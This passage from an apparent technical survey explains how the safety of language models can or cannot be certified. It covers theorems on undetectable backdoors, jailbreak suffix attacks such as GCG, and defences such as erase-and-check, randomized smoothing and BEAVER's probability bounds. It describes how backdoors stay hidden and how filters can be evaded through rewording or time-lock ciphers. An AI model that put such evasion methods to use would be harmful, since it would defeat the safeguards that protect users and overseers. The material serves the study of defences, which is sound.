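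A model of this kind can be safe only if some hash values have no preimage. Suppose the function maps 128-bit triggers to 256-bit values. Then at most 2^128 of the 2^256 values have a preimage, so a random value has one with probability at most 2^−128. Suppose also that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random values. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

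One version of the model stores a random value and is almost certainly safe, while another stores the function's output for a secret trigger and is unsafe. A sound certifier never certifies the unsafe version. If it certified the safe version even occasionally, its verdicts would help distinguish random values from the function's outputs, which the assumption rules out. Any efficient and sound certifier must therefore fail to certify almost all safe models of this type, even with full access to the weights.

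### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for the case where a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company might add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if secure digital signatures exist, every classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient inspector can tell apart from the original. The inspector cannot find even one input on which the two versions differ. The theorem assumes that the inspector can only query the classifier, not examine its internals.

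In other theorems, the inspector has the full description of the model and its training data, but these theorems cover only two training methods. Both methods use randomly drawn features, one with Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. For the Fourier method, detecting the backdoor is infeasible if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the ReLU method, it is infeasible if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to one another.

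These theorems limit certificates of robustness. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input flips their answers. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a small change that flips its answer. A sound and efficient certifier must reject the backdoored classifier, and because it cannot distinguish the two, it must also reject nearly all the robust ones.

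None of these theorems covers an inspector who reads the weights of a transformer language model. The theorem that covers every model applies only to inspectors who don't read the weights. The white-box theorems don't cover transformers, and they require a trainer who tampers with the random numbers used in training, although the backdoor stays hidden even if the inspector sees those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that training followed the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the customer supplies or can check. Producing such a proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and it wouldn't show whether an honestly trained model has harmful inputs.

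### When defence is possible

Training may not be able to produce the hardest kinds of trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The labels follow a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn a close approximation of it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

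Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, but both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a standard cryptographic problem.

This is good evidence that hand-built networks can be harder to analyse than trained ones. It is less useful for certification, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, while a certifier has none and doesn't know whether a trigger exists. Kaneko also excludes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems.

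It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each request looks random, so all three answers are right at least about 55 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs were bad.

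The paper extends this approach to machine learning when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions with a simple mathematical structure. This structure lets us combine the answers to random questions into an answer to the original one. Requests to a chatbot have no obvious structure of this kind, so we cannot replace a question about chemistry with several random prompts and add up the replies.

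Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than a certificate. Their defender only has to judge one input at a time while the model is running. The work came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that also tries to estimate rare failures from a model's weights. It describes defence as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no.
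2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction q of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender almost always wins if q is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns new functions from these examples, and takes a vote of their answers on the input being tested. The learned functions are unlikely to reproduce rare behaviour, so if the vote disagrees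 with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

A defender with limited computation can still use this strategy for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Some defences take much less computation than learning. For example, a decision tree answers by following a chain of yes-or-no tests, and when inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check whether the chain is suspiciously long. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the source.

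A trained transformer probably lies between decision trees and arbitrary circuits, but the theorems don't establish where. The game also picks the trigger at random, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak chooses the prompt. Christiano and colleagues note that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

### Can a long enough prompt elicit anything?

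The hardness results concern how difficult it is to prove that a model is safe, not whether it is safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that under certain conditions a harmful prompt must exist, in which case certification would be impossible.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. A prompt made of sentences typical of the bad component acts as evidence for it. Each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + η, with a length in sentences of:

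> (log(1/α) + log(1/η) + log 4) / β

The prompt's length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt. For example, if log(1/α) = 20, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and η = 0.01, the formula then gives 2.6, so three sentences would be enough. These values of β and η are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama language models.

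The theorem requires more than a positive probability of bad behaviour. It requires a persistent bad "character" that a prompt can bring out, and the good and bad components must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a harmful sentence after every prompt, regardless of what came before. No prompt could raise that chance. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no component keeps behaving badly. A run of n harmful sentences has a probability of 10^(−9n), which shrinks below any fixed α. Training that taught a model to return to good behaviour after a bad passage could also break the theorem's conditions.

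Real models do seem to have something like these characters. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, then used it to write prompts for the original. They estimated from their measurements that it would take about three sentences to make the original misbehave, and it did start to misbehave at around that length. Adding the standard instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for the bad component, and the behaviours were fairly mild, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible for a 2023 model but doesn't show that every model has a bad component for every kind of harm.

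### From continuous inputs to real tokens

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the architecture alone. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If its architecture made a language model surjective from prompts to answers, every harmful answer would have a prompt that produces it, and safety training could not change that.

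Their main theorem concerns a standard building block of transformers:

> g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

The function x + f(LN(x)) is surjective, meaning that for every output y, some input x produces it. Here x is a list of numbers, f is any continuous function, such as an attention layer, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales its input to a limited size. Because LN(x) is bounded, f(LN(x)) is bounded too. An input x produces y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always stays within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball of points into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the x we need. The argument works for any weights. It also extends to a whole stack of transformer layers, because chaining surjective functions gives another surjective function.

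However, the theorem assumes an attacker who can input any numbers, while a user can only input tokens. Almost no point in the embedding space is a token, so the x that produces a harmful output will almost never correspond to a real prompt. There are finitely many prompts of a given length but infinitely many possible output vectors, so the network cannot be surjective in this sense on real prompts.

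Writing an answer also takes many steps. After the first token, the model's output becomes part of its input, so the attacker no longer controls every position. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails after two steps, even if the attacker can choose any numbers for the prompt and the model feeds its raw output vector back in. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the second output must lie within a fixed distance of the first. They state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. The failure of surjectivity does not make the model safe, because the reachable outputs may include harmful text.

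In an experiment on GPT-2, researchers searched for input vectors that would make the network's final layer produce sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, published long after the model was trained. They recovered a 37-word sentence. But they chose a separate input vector for each position and had to know the sentence in advance, so they learned nothing new from the model. The theorem is more worrying for a robot that takes continuous measurements as input, where an attacker may know exactly which dangerous movement to aim for.

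The theorem does limit one way of proving a language model safe, which is to let the input range over the whole embedding space. Over that space, a claim such as "this token is never the most probable next one" is false for almost all settings of the weights, provided the token's output embedding points in a sufficiently distinct direction. The claim may still be true for every real prompt. A proof that covers all prompts therefore has to use the fact that only certain points in the space are tokens, or at least keep the regions it covers close to those points.

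## Certificates for the filter that guards a model

Companies often place a filter in front of a language model, usually a much smaller network, that blocks prompts that look harmful. The filter only labels each prompt as harmful or not, whereas the model generates long text, so there is much less to prove. The claim changes from "no prompt leads the model to harmful output" to "no harmful prompt in a stated set gets past the filter".

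### Erase-and-check

Many automated attacks add a string of tokens to an unchanged harmful request. A well-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix that makes the model comply. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. Suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time against models such as GPT-3.5.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, propose a defence called erase-and-check. The filter F examines the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If F flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt. This gives a guarantee for every harmful request P that F recognises:

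> If F flags P, then erase-and-check blocks P + α for every suffix α of at most d tokens.

Suppose the attacker's suffix has 7 tokens and d is 20. When the procedure removes the last 7 tokens, only P remains, and F flags it. This happens whichever tokens the attacker chose and however the attacker found them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all.

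The proof does not depend on the filter's weights. It also works for a filter that answers partly at random, and the chance of blocking P + α is then at least the chance of flagging P. The certified detection rate is therefore easy to measure by running the filter on plain harmful requests with no attack. Kumar and colleagues did this with AdvBench, a set of 520 such requests. Llama 2, instructed to label each request, flagged 92 per cent. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all the remaining 120. Without erasing, DistilBERT's detection rate fell to zero once GCG could add 12 tokens.

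The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column gives the count for a 100-token prompt, including the added tokens, with d = 20:

| Where the tokens go | Growth for a prompt of n tokens | Checks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n·d | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | about 7 × 10^20 |

Each additional block multiplies the count by roughly n·d. With DistilBERT as the filter, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt on a single graphics processor. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. The test prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so longer prompts would take far more time. Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants, such as checking a random 30 per cent of the shortened prompts. This caught over 90 per cent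 of GCG's suffix attacks but provides no certificate, because it may skip the one version that matters.

Every extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter correctly passed 97 per cent of harmless prompts and DistilBERT 98 per cent. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which were questions on topics such as Marie Curie and solar energy, and few resembled a harmful request. Erase-and-check would block a harmless prompt such as "Explain how to build a bomb shelter", because removing the last word leaves a request that a good filter should flag. A more accurate filter would not help, because the guarantee treats "shelter" like any other suffix. It rests on the assumption that adding words never makes a harmful request harmless, which is sometimes false.

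### Randomized smoothing

Most other certified defences for language models build on randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than:

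> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f returns the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 3 per cent of their full range each.

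The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the altered version. If the change is small relative to the noise, the clouds largely overlap, so an answer that f gives on almost all of the first cloud must also be its answer on most of the second. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier with the given probabilities that is easiest to fool, and R is the distance at which its answer could flip. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

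The method only runs f and never analyses its layers, so it avoids the loosening that limits bound propagation and works for networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12 per cent at a radius of 3. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds. The method estimates the probabilities from these copies, so each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

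Text is harder to smooth. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens, since there is nothing halfway between two words. The noise can instead mask or replace whole tokens at random, and the radius becomes the number of tokens an attacker may change. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive certificates of this kind for filters. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β, and g(x) is the filter's average harm score over the masked copies of prompt x. If an attacker changes d tokens to produce x′, then:

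> g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d)

If the noise masks each token with probability β, it masks all d changed tokens with probability β^d, and the filter then receives the same text from the original and changed prompts. Suppose β = 0.9, the filter gives every masked copy of the original the maximum score of 1, and the system blocks prompts that average at least 0.5. The changed prompt's average score is then at least 0.53 for six changed tokens but only 0.48 for seven, so the certificate covers up to six. Even this limited guarantee requires a filter that can recognise a harmful request from about a tenth of its tokens.

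Chen and colleagues got their best results by replacing tokens at random instead of masking them. The certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens on AdvBench with GPT-4o as the filter, and 6.41 with Llama-3-8B when changes were allowed only in a region after the request.

Erase-and-check covers much longer suffixes than smoothing because it blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, while smoothing needs a majority or a high average. One flagged version is enough because an attacker wants a harmful prompt to look harmless and has little reason to want the reverse. Kumar and colleagues show that with a majority vote, their procedure could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. However, smoothing can cover changes to the words of the request itself, while erase-and-check only covers additions.

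Smoothing can also be applied to the language model's answers. SmoothLLM, which Robey (2025) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and aggregates the outputs. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of attacks declines gradually as more characters change. That paper assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. It bases its bounds on measurements of two known attacks, so they would not hold for a new attack that survives such changes better. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, and its own method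 needs no access to the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues also define a certificate for a model's answers, using a judge that labels each answer safe or unsafe. They expect this certificate to be difficult to obtain in practice, and they certify only the filter. Their bounds, like those of Cohen and colleagues, are the best possible for a method that only observes outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that better bounds would need information about the network itself.

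### Verification inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do use the filter's weights. They study guardrail classifiers, which are transformers trained to score text for harm. The transformer first converts the text into a list of numbers h, its representation. A simple output layer then computes the score:

> f(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. Proofs about the whole transformer run into the attention problems described earlier, so Kezins and colleagues verify only the output layer.

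The method first defines a harmful region in the classifier's space of representations, called the pre-activation space. It runs 10,000 examples of toxic text through the classifier, collects their representations, and draws a hyperrectangle (a box with many dimensions) around them, so that each coordinate h_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. It then rotates the box to fit the data more closely, and the proof remains exact.

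The question is then whether every point in the box scores above τ. The sigmoid is monotonic, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, so the lowest score occurs where w·h + b is smallest. Each coordinate contributes separately to this sum. The worst case therefore takes the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

> z_min = b + Σ min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i)

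If sigmoid(z_min) is above τ, the whole box is certified. Llama-3.1-8B represents a text as 4,096 numbers, so its box has 2^4096 corners, but only one needs checking.

For example, if the score is sigmoid(2h₁ − h₂) and the box spans h₁ from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest score in the box is 0.73, at h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1. The box is therefore certified for a threshold of 0.5. A new harmful example at h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 0 scores 0.60, so the classifier flags it too. But extending the box to include this example lowers the minimum score to 0.35, at h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 1, so the certificate fails even though the classifier was right about every example.

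Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT (a 2018 language model from Google), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not certify any of the boxes, even after grouping similar examples and drawing a smaller box around each group.

They also tried a probabilistic version, which describes the harmful representations by a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clouds. The output layer turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of values of w·h + b, so the share of harmful text that the classifier should flag has an exact formula:

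> P = Σ π_c · [1 − Φ((t − w·μ_c − b) / s_c)]

For each cloud c, π_c is its share of the total, μ_c is its centre and s_c is its spread in the direction of w. The number t is the value of w·h + b at which the score equals τ. Kezins and colleagues computed P for two thresholds. The standard threshold gave the best balance of errors on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the cautious threshold was the lowest score of any harmful example in that set.

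| Classifier | Standard threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful examples | P at the standard threshold | P at the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 80% |

The third column shows that, for each classifier, at least one harmful example already scored far below the threshold. The single box contains all 10,000 examples by construction, so its certificate was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the examples would have revealed the problem, so much of the verification added little. The failures do show how little a small test can establish, since the Llama classifier had flagged all 100 harmful test examples and passed 97 of the 100 harmless ones.

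The Gaussian figures are average-case estimates that depend on how well the clouds describe harmful text. BERT's 100 per cent is a rounded figure for the fitted clouds, and the cautious threshold of 0.13 still misses the example that scored 0.070. That threshold also flags 59 of the 100 harmless test examples. Llama-3.1-8B had too few examples to fit clouds of arbitrary shape, so Kezins and colleagues ignored correlations between coordinates, which may distort the estimate.

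### From a certified filter to a safe model

Even if a box had passed, the proof would cover a new harmful prompt only if the prompt's representation fell inside the box, and many would not. Kezins and colleagues built a box for Llama-3.1-8B from 9,900 examples, and it contained only 23 of 100 unseen harmful ones. The examples were all toxic language, so the boxes also provide no assurance about other kinds of harmful prompt, such as requests for help with weapons.

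The only general way to find out whether a prompt's representation lies in the box is to run the transformer on it, and the output layer then classifies the prompt directly. Certifying a set of prompts without running them would require a proof that the transformer maps all of them into the box. That proof would require bounding attention, which verifying the output layer alone was meant to avoid.

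Like the boxes in the safeNLP problems, this box contains points that no text produces, so a proof can fail because of one of them. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert such a point back into text, so a failed certificate doesn't give engineers a prompt they could use to fix the classifier.

Erase-and-check avoids these problems because its guarantee applies to actual text. Nobody has to list the harmful prompts in advance, but the filter has to recognise them. The certificate does not cover the 8 per cent of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 missed, and the detection rate on other requests could be much lower. An attacker can also reword a request or present it as part of a story instead of adding tokens to it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the certificate does not apply when the harm lies in the wording as a whole, because erasing tokens then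 cannot recover a plainly harmful request.

A filter that makes no mistakes on text it can understand might still fail to protect a more capable model, because an attacker could write a request in a cipher that only the model can decode. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. They construct a model that opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish prompts containing them from innocent ones. The model is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that every model has this weakness. A filter as powerful as the model could open the puzzles, but developers would then need some assurance about the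 filter's own behaviour.

Certified filters can rule out a whole class of attacks, and the compute they need doesn't depend on the size of the model they guard. The same DistilBERT filter could guard a model with a billion parameters or a trillion, even one whose weights are secret. An attacker who can no longer append an automatically generated suffix has to find another method, which may take more skill or time. Erase-and-check is therefore a reasonable addition to other defences, especially for short prompts and suffix attacks, though it helps less if attackers can easily switch to rewording. Companies also rely on filters without certificates, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose safety claims are based on red-teaming.

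A filter on the model's answers can support a broader claim. If a fixed program checks each complete answer and withholds any that it flags, no prompt can make the system release a flagged answer, however large the model is. This satisfies the original formula for all prompts with ε = 0, but only if H is the filter's own verdict. An accurate verdict may be unattainable when harm depends on an answer's consequences. Ball and colleagues show, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist, that for some models and definitions of harm no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones.

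## Proven probability bounds for one prompt or one set of prompts

Certified filters leave the language model itself unexamined. Another way to make the problem smaller is to keep the whole model but fix the prompt. If X contains a single prompt x₀, the claim becomes:

> Pr[ H(x₀, M(x₀)) = 1 ] ≤ ε

When the prompt is fixed, only the answer can vary. There are too many possible answers to list, but the model assigns each one an exact probability, and sometimes a few answers account for most of the total probability. A verifier that finds those few can bound the probability of harm without examining the rest.

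### Searching the tree of answers

*BEAVER* describes a verifier of the same name. For a given prompt, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability P that the answer has some required property, such as containing no insecure code. The probability of harm is then 1 − P.

The verifier builds a tree called a token trie. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. One forward pass (a single run of the model) gives the probability of every possible next token, so it supplies all the branches from one point in the tree. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's answer begins with those tokens. The current tips of the tree form the frontier. Some are complete answers, which finish with a special end token, and the rest are unfinished.

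The first version of the paper, from December 2025, requires the property to be prefix-closed, meaning that if an answer has the property, so does every beginning of that answer. If a beginning breaks the property, every continuation of it does too, so the verifier can discard them all. For example, "the answer never contains this command" is prefix-closed, but "the answer is a full date" is not, because "2024-10-15" passes while its beginning "2024" fails.

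The bounds follow from the frontier:

> P_LB = total probability of the complete answers on the frontier
>
> P_UB = P_LB + total probability of the unfinished answers on the frontier

The lower bound counts every unfinished answer as breaking the property, and the upper bound counts every one as keeping it.

Suppose a model has only three tokens: "ls" (a command that lists files), "rm" (one that deletes them), and the end token. The property is that the answer never contains "rm".

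1. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.7, "rm" 0.1 and the end token 0.2. The verifier discards "rm". The empty answer is complete and acceptable, so P_LB = 0.2. Adding the unfinished answer "ls" gives P_UB = 0.9.
2. The second pass starts from "ls" and gives the end token 0.8, another "ls" 0.15 and "rm" 0.05. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.56 for the complete answer "ls", 0.105 for "ls ls" and 0.035 for "ls rm", which the verifier discards. Now P_LB = 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76 and P_UB = 0.76 + 0.105 = 0.865.

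Two forward passes prove that the model produces "rm" with a probability between 13.5 and 24 per cent. A third would start from "ls ls", the only unfinished answer left.

BEAVER expands the most probable unfinished answer first. A 2026 revision of *BEAVER* proves that no other order is faster. To bring every unfinished answer below a chosen probability t, any verifier that grows the tree one pass at a time must expand every unfinished answer more probable than t, and BEAVER expands only those. The probabilities of unfinished answers of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/t of them exceed t. For answers of up to 32 tokens and t = 0.001, the search takes fewer than 32,000 passes whatever the size of the model, although each pass takes more computation in a larger model.

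These bounds hold with certainty for the probabilities the model returned. According to the revision, these probabilities varied slightly from run to run, so the rounding problem described earlier affects this method too.

### How tight the bounds are

The first version tested four open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, at temperature 1 and with at most 100 forward passes per prompt. On 100 mathematical word problems, it showed that the average probability of a correct answer from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was between 34.3 and 35.6 per cent. The comparison method, which samples whole answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, gave a range of 34.1 to 43.3 per cent. Across the four models, BEAVER's intervals were six to eight times narrower.

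The other two tasks concerned harm. One used 100 prompts designed to extract email addresses found in the published emails of the energy company Enron. BEAVER proved that Qwen3-4B would leak a listed address with a probability above 10 per cent on 67 of these prompts, while the comparison method proved this for 15. The other task used 204 prompts that encouraged insecure Rust code, and the corresponding counts were 68 for BEAVER and 9 for the comparison method.

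The revised method no longer requires a prefix-closed property, and H only has to judge complete answers. The verifier may still check unfinished answers to save time when a violation can't be repaired. The mathematical task didn't quite fit the old definition, because an unfinished formula isn't a correct solution, and the revision replaces it with a task on toxic text. The revision also switches from Rust to C and C++, adds a fifth model, and allows up to 2,500 passes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks.

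BEAVER's advantage over the comparison method depends heavily on the task and the number of passes available. With more passes, the comparison method sometimes nearly matches BEAVER. For the larger model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it proved a risk above 10 per cent on 95 of 300 code prompts, compared with BEAVER's 97. On toxicity, it did so for 4 prompts, compared with BEAVER's 93.

*BEAVER* calls a prompt safe if P is at least 90 per cent, so a "safe" prompt may still produce harm one time in ten. Even this modest standard is hard to prove. The table shows what happened on 300 code prompts with Qwen3-4B as the verifier expanded less and less probable beginnings:

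| Threshold t | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap between the bounds | Prompts proved safe | Prompts left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 24 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 53 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 93 | 99 |

Each row takes over five times as many passes as the one before and narrows the gap by less than 40 per cent. If that pattern continued, an average gap of one in a million would take around 10^22 passes per prompt. The verifier also saves memory by dropping very improbable branches and counting them as undecided. On the code task these branches held an average of 2.4 per cent of the probability, and further searching cannot remove that part of the gap.

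Safe behaviour can be especially hard to certify because a model can refuse in so many ways. The revision tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It sampled chains in response to prompts that invited toxic text, then bounded the probability of a toxic answer after each chain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 chains contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved only one of the answer distributions that followed safe and nine risky. It left the other 291 undecided because the probability was spread over many different refusals, each too improbable for BEAVER to reach.

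### Bounds from sampling

Sampling can give much smaller upper bounds if we accept a small chance that the bound is wrong. We run the model n times on the same prompt, count the harmful answers, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) for p, the probability of a harmful answer. The upper end is the largest p at which a count this low or lower is still plausible at the chosen confidence level, and the lower end is the smallest p at which a count this high or higher is still plausible. The method assumes only that the answers are independent and come from the same distribution.

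The calculation is simple when none of the n answers is harmful. If each answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent upper bound, we set this equal to 0.05:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end and gives an upper bound of about 3.7/n.

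Proving that harm occurs at most once in a million answers therefore takes about 3 million harmless samples, and proving a limit of once in a billion takes about 3 billion. At 500 tokens per answer, 3 billion samples contain 1.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as GPT-3's training text, and they cover only one prompt. By comparison, cutting the chance of a wrong bound from 5 per cent to one in a million multiplies the number of samples by only 4.6.

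A single harmful answer among 3 million would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in a million. The testers couldn't keep sampling until the bound fell below their target, because the stated confidence applies to a sample size fixed in advance.

We can compare this with the last row of the table above. The same 6,126 forward passes would produce about 190 answers of 32 tokens, and if all were harmless, the rule of three would bound the probability of harm at 1.6 per cent. BEAVER's average gap was 15 per cent. BEAVER outperformed a different "sampling" method, which only counted the exact probabilities of answers it had seen. BEAVER is the better choice when a few short answers dominate or when a bound must hold with certainty. Clopper–Pearson is far more efficient for showing that harm is rare across many possible answers.

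### Using features to find rare harmful answers

Sampling is poor at proving that rare harm exists. If no sample is harmful, the lower bound is zero, however many answers the testers have drawn. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree for harmful answers and use the model's activations to decide where to look:

1. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions.
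2. They run the tested model on both groups, average its activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v that tends to go with harmful text.
3. They give each unfinished answer y a score, which is high if y is probable and its activations point along v.
4. They expand the answer with the highest score by adding its K most probable next tokens. When H flags an answer, they add its probability to the lower bound and leave that branch.

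The score is:

> f(y) = ( b/length(y) + Σ cos(v, r_l(y)) ) · Pr(y | x₀)

Here r_l(y) is the activation at layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. The cosine is 1 if an activation points exactly along v and −1 if it points the opposite way. The constant b keeps short answers in the search, because their first few tokens may not look harmful yet. This search uses half the budget. The other half goes to extending promising answers with the most probable next token until they become harmful or reach the maximum length.

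The lower bound is sound even if the direction v has nothing to do with harm, because the bound adds up the exact probabilities of answers that H has flagged. The direction only affects the order of the search, so a bad one wastes computation.

Nazeri and colleagues tested requests for dangerous or illegal information, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, sampling found no harmful output and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9 per cent for its probability. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 6 × 10^−7, so an attacker would need at most about 1.7 million attempts on average. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the best lower bound was 3 × 10^−14, and at lower temperatures some bounds were under 10^−30, too small to matter in practice.

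Most of these experiments defined an answer as harmful if it contained any word from a short banned list. One flagged answer warned that hacking without consent is illegal and then named a general networking package. The lower bound is correct under this definition, but some of the probability it counts may come from answers that most people would find harmless.

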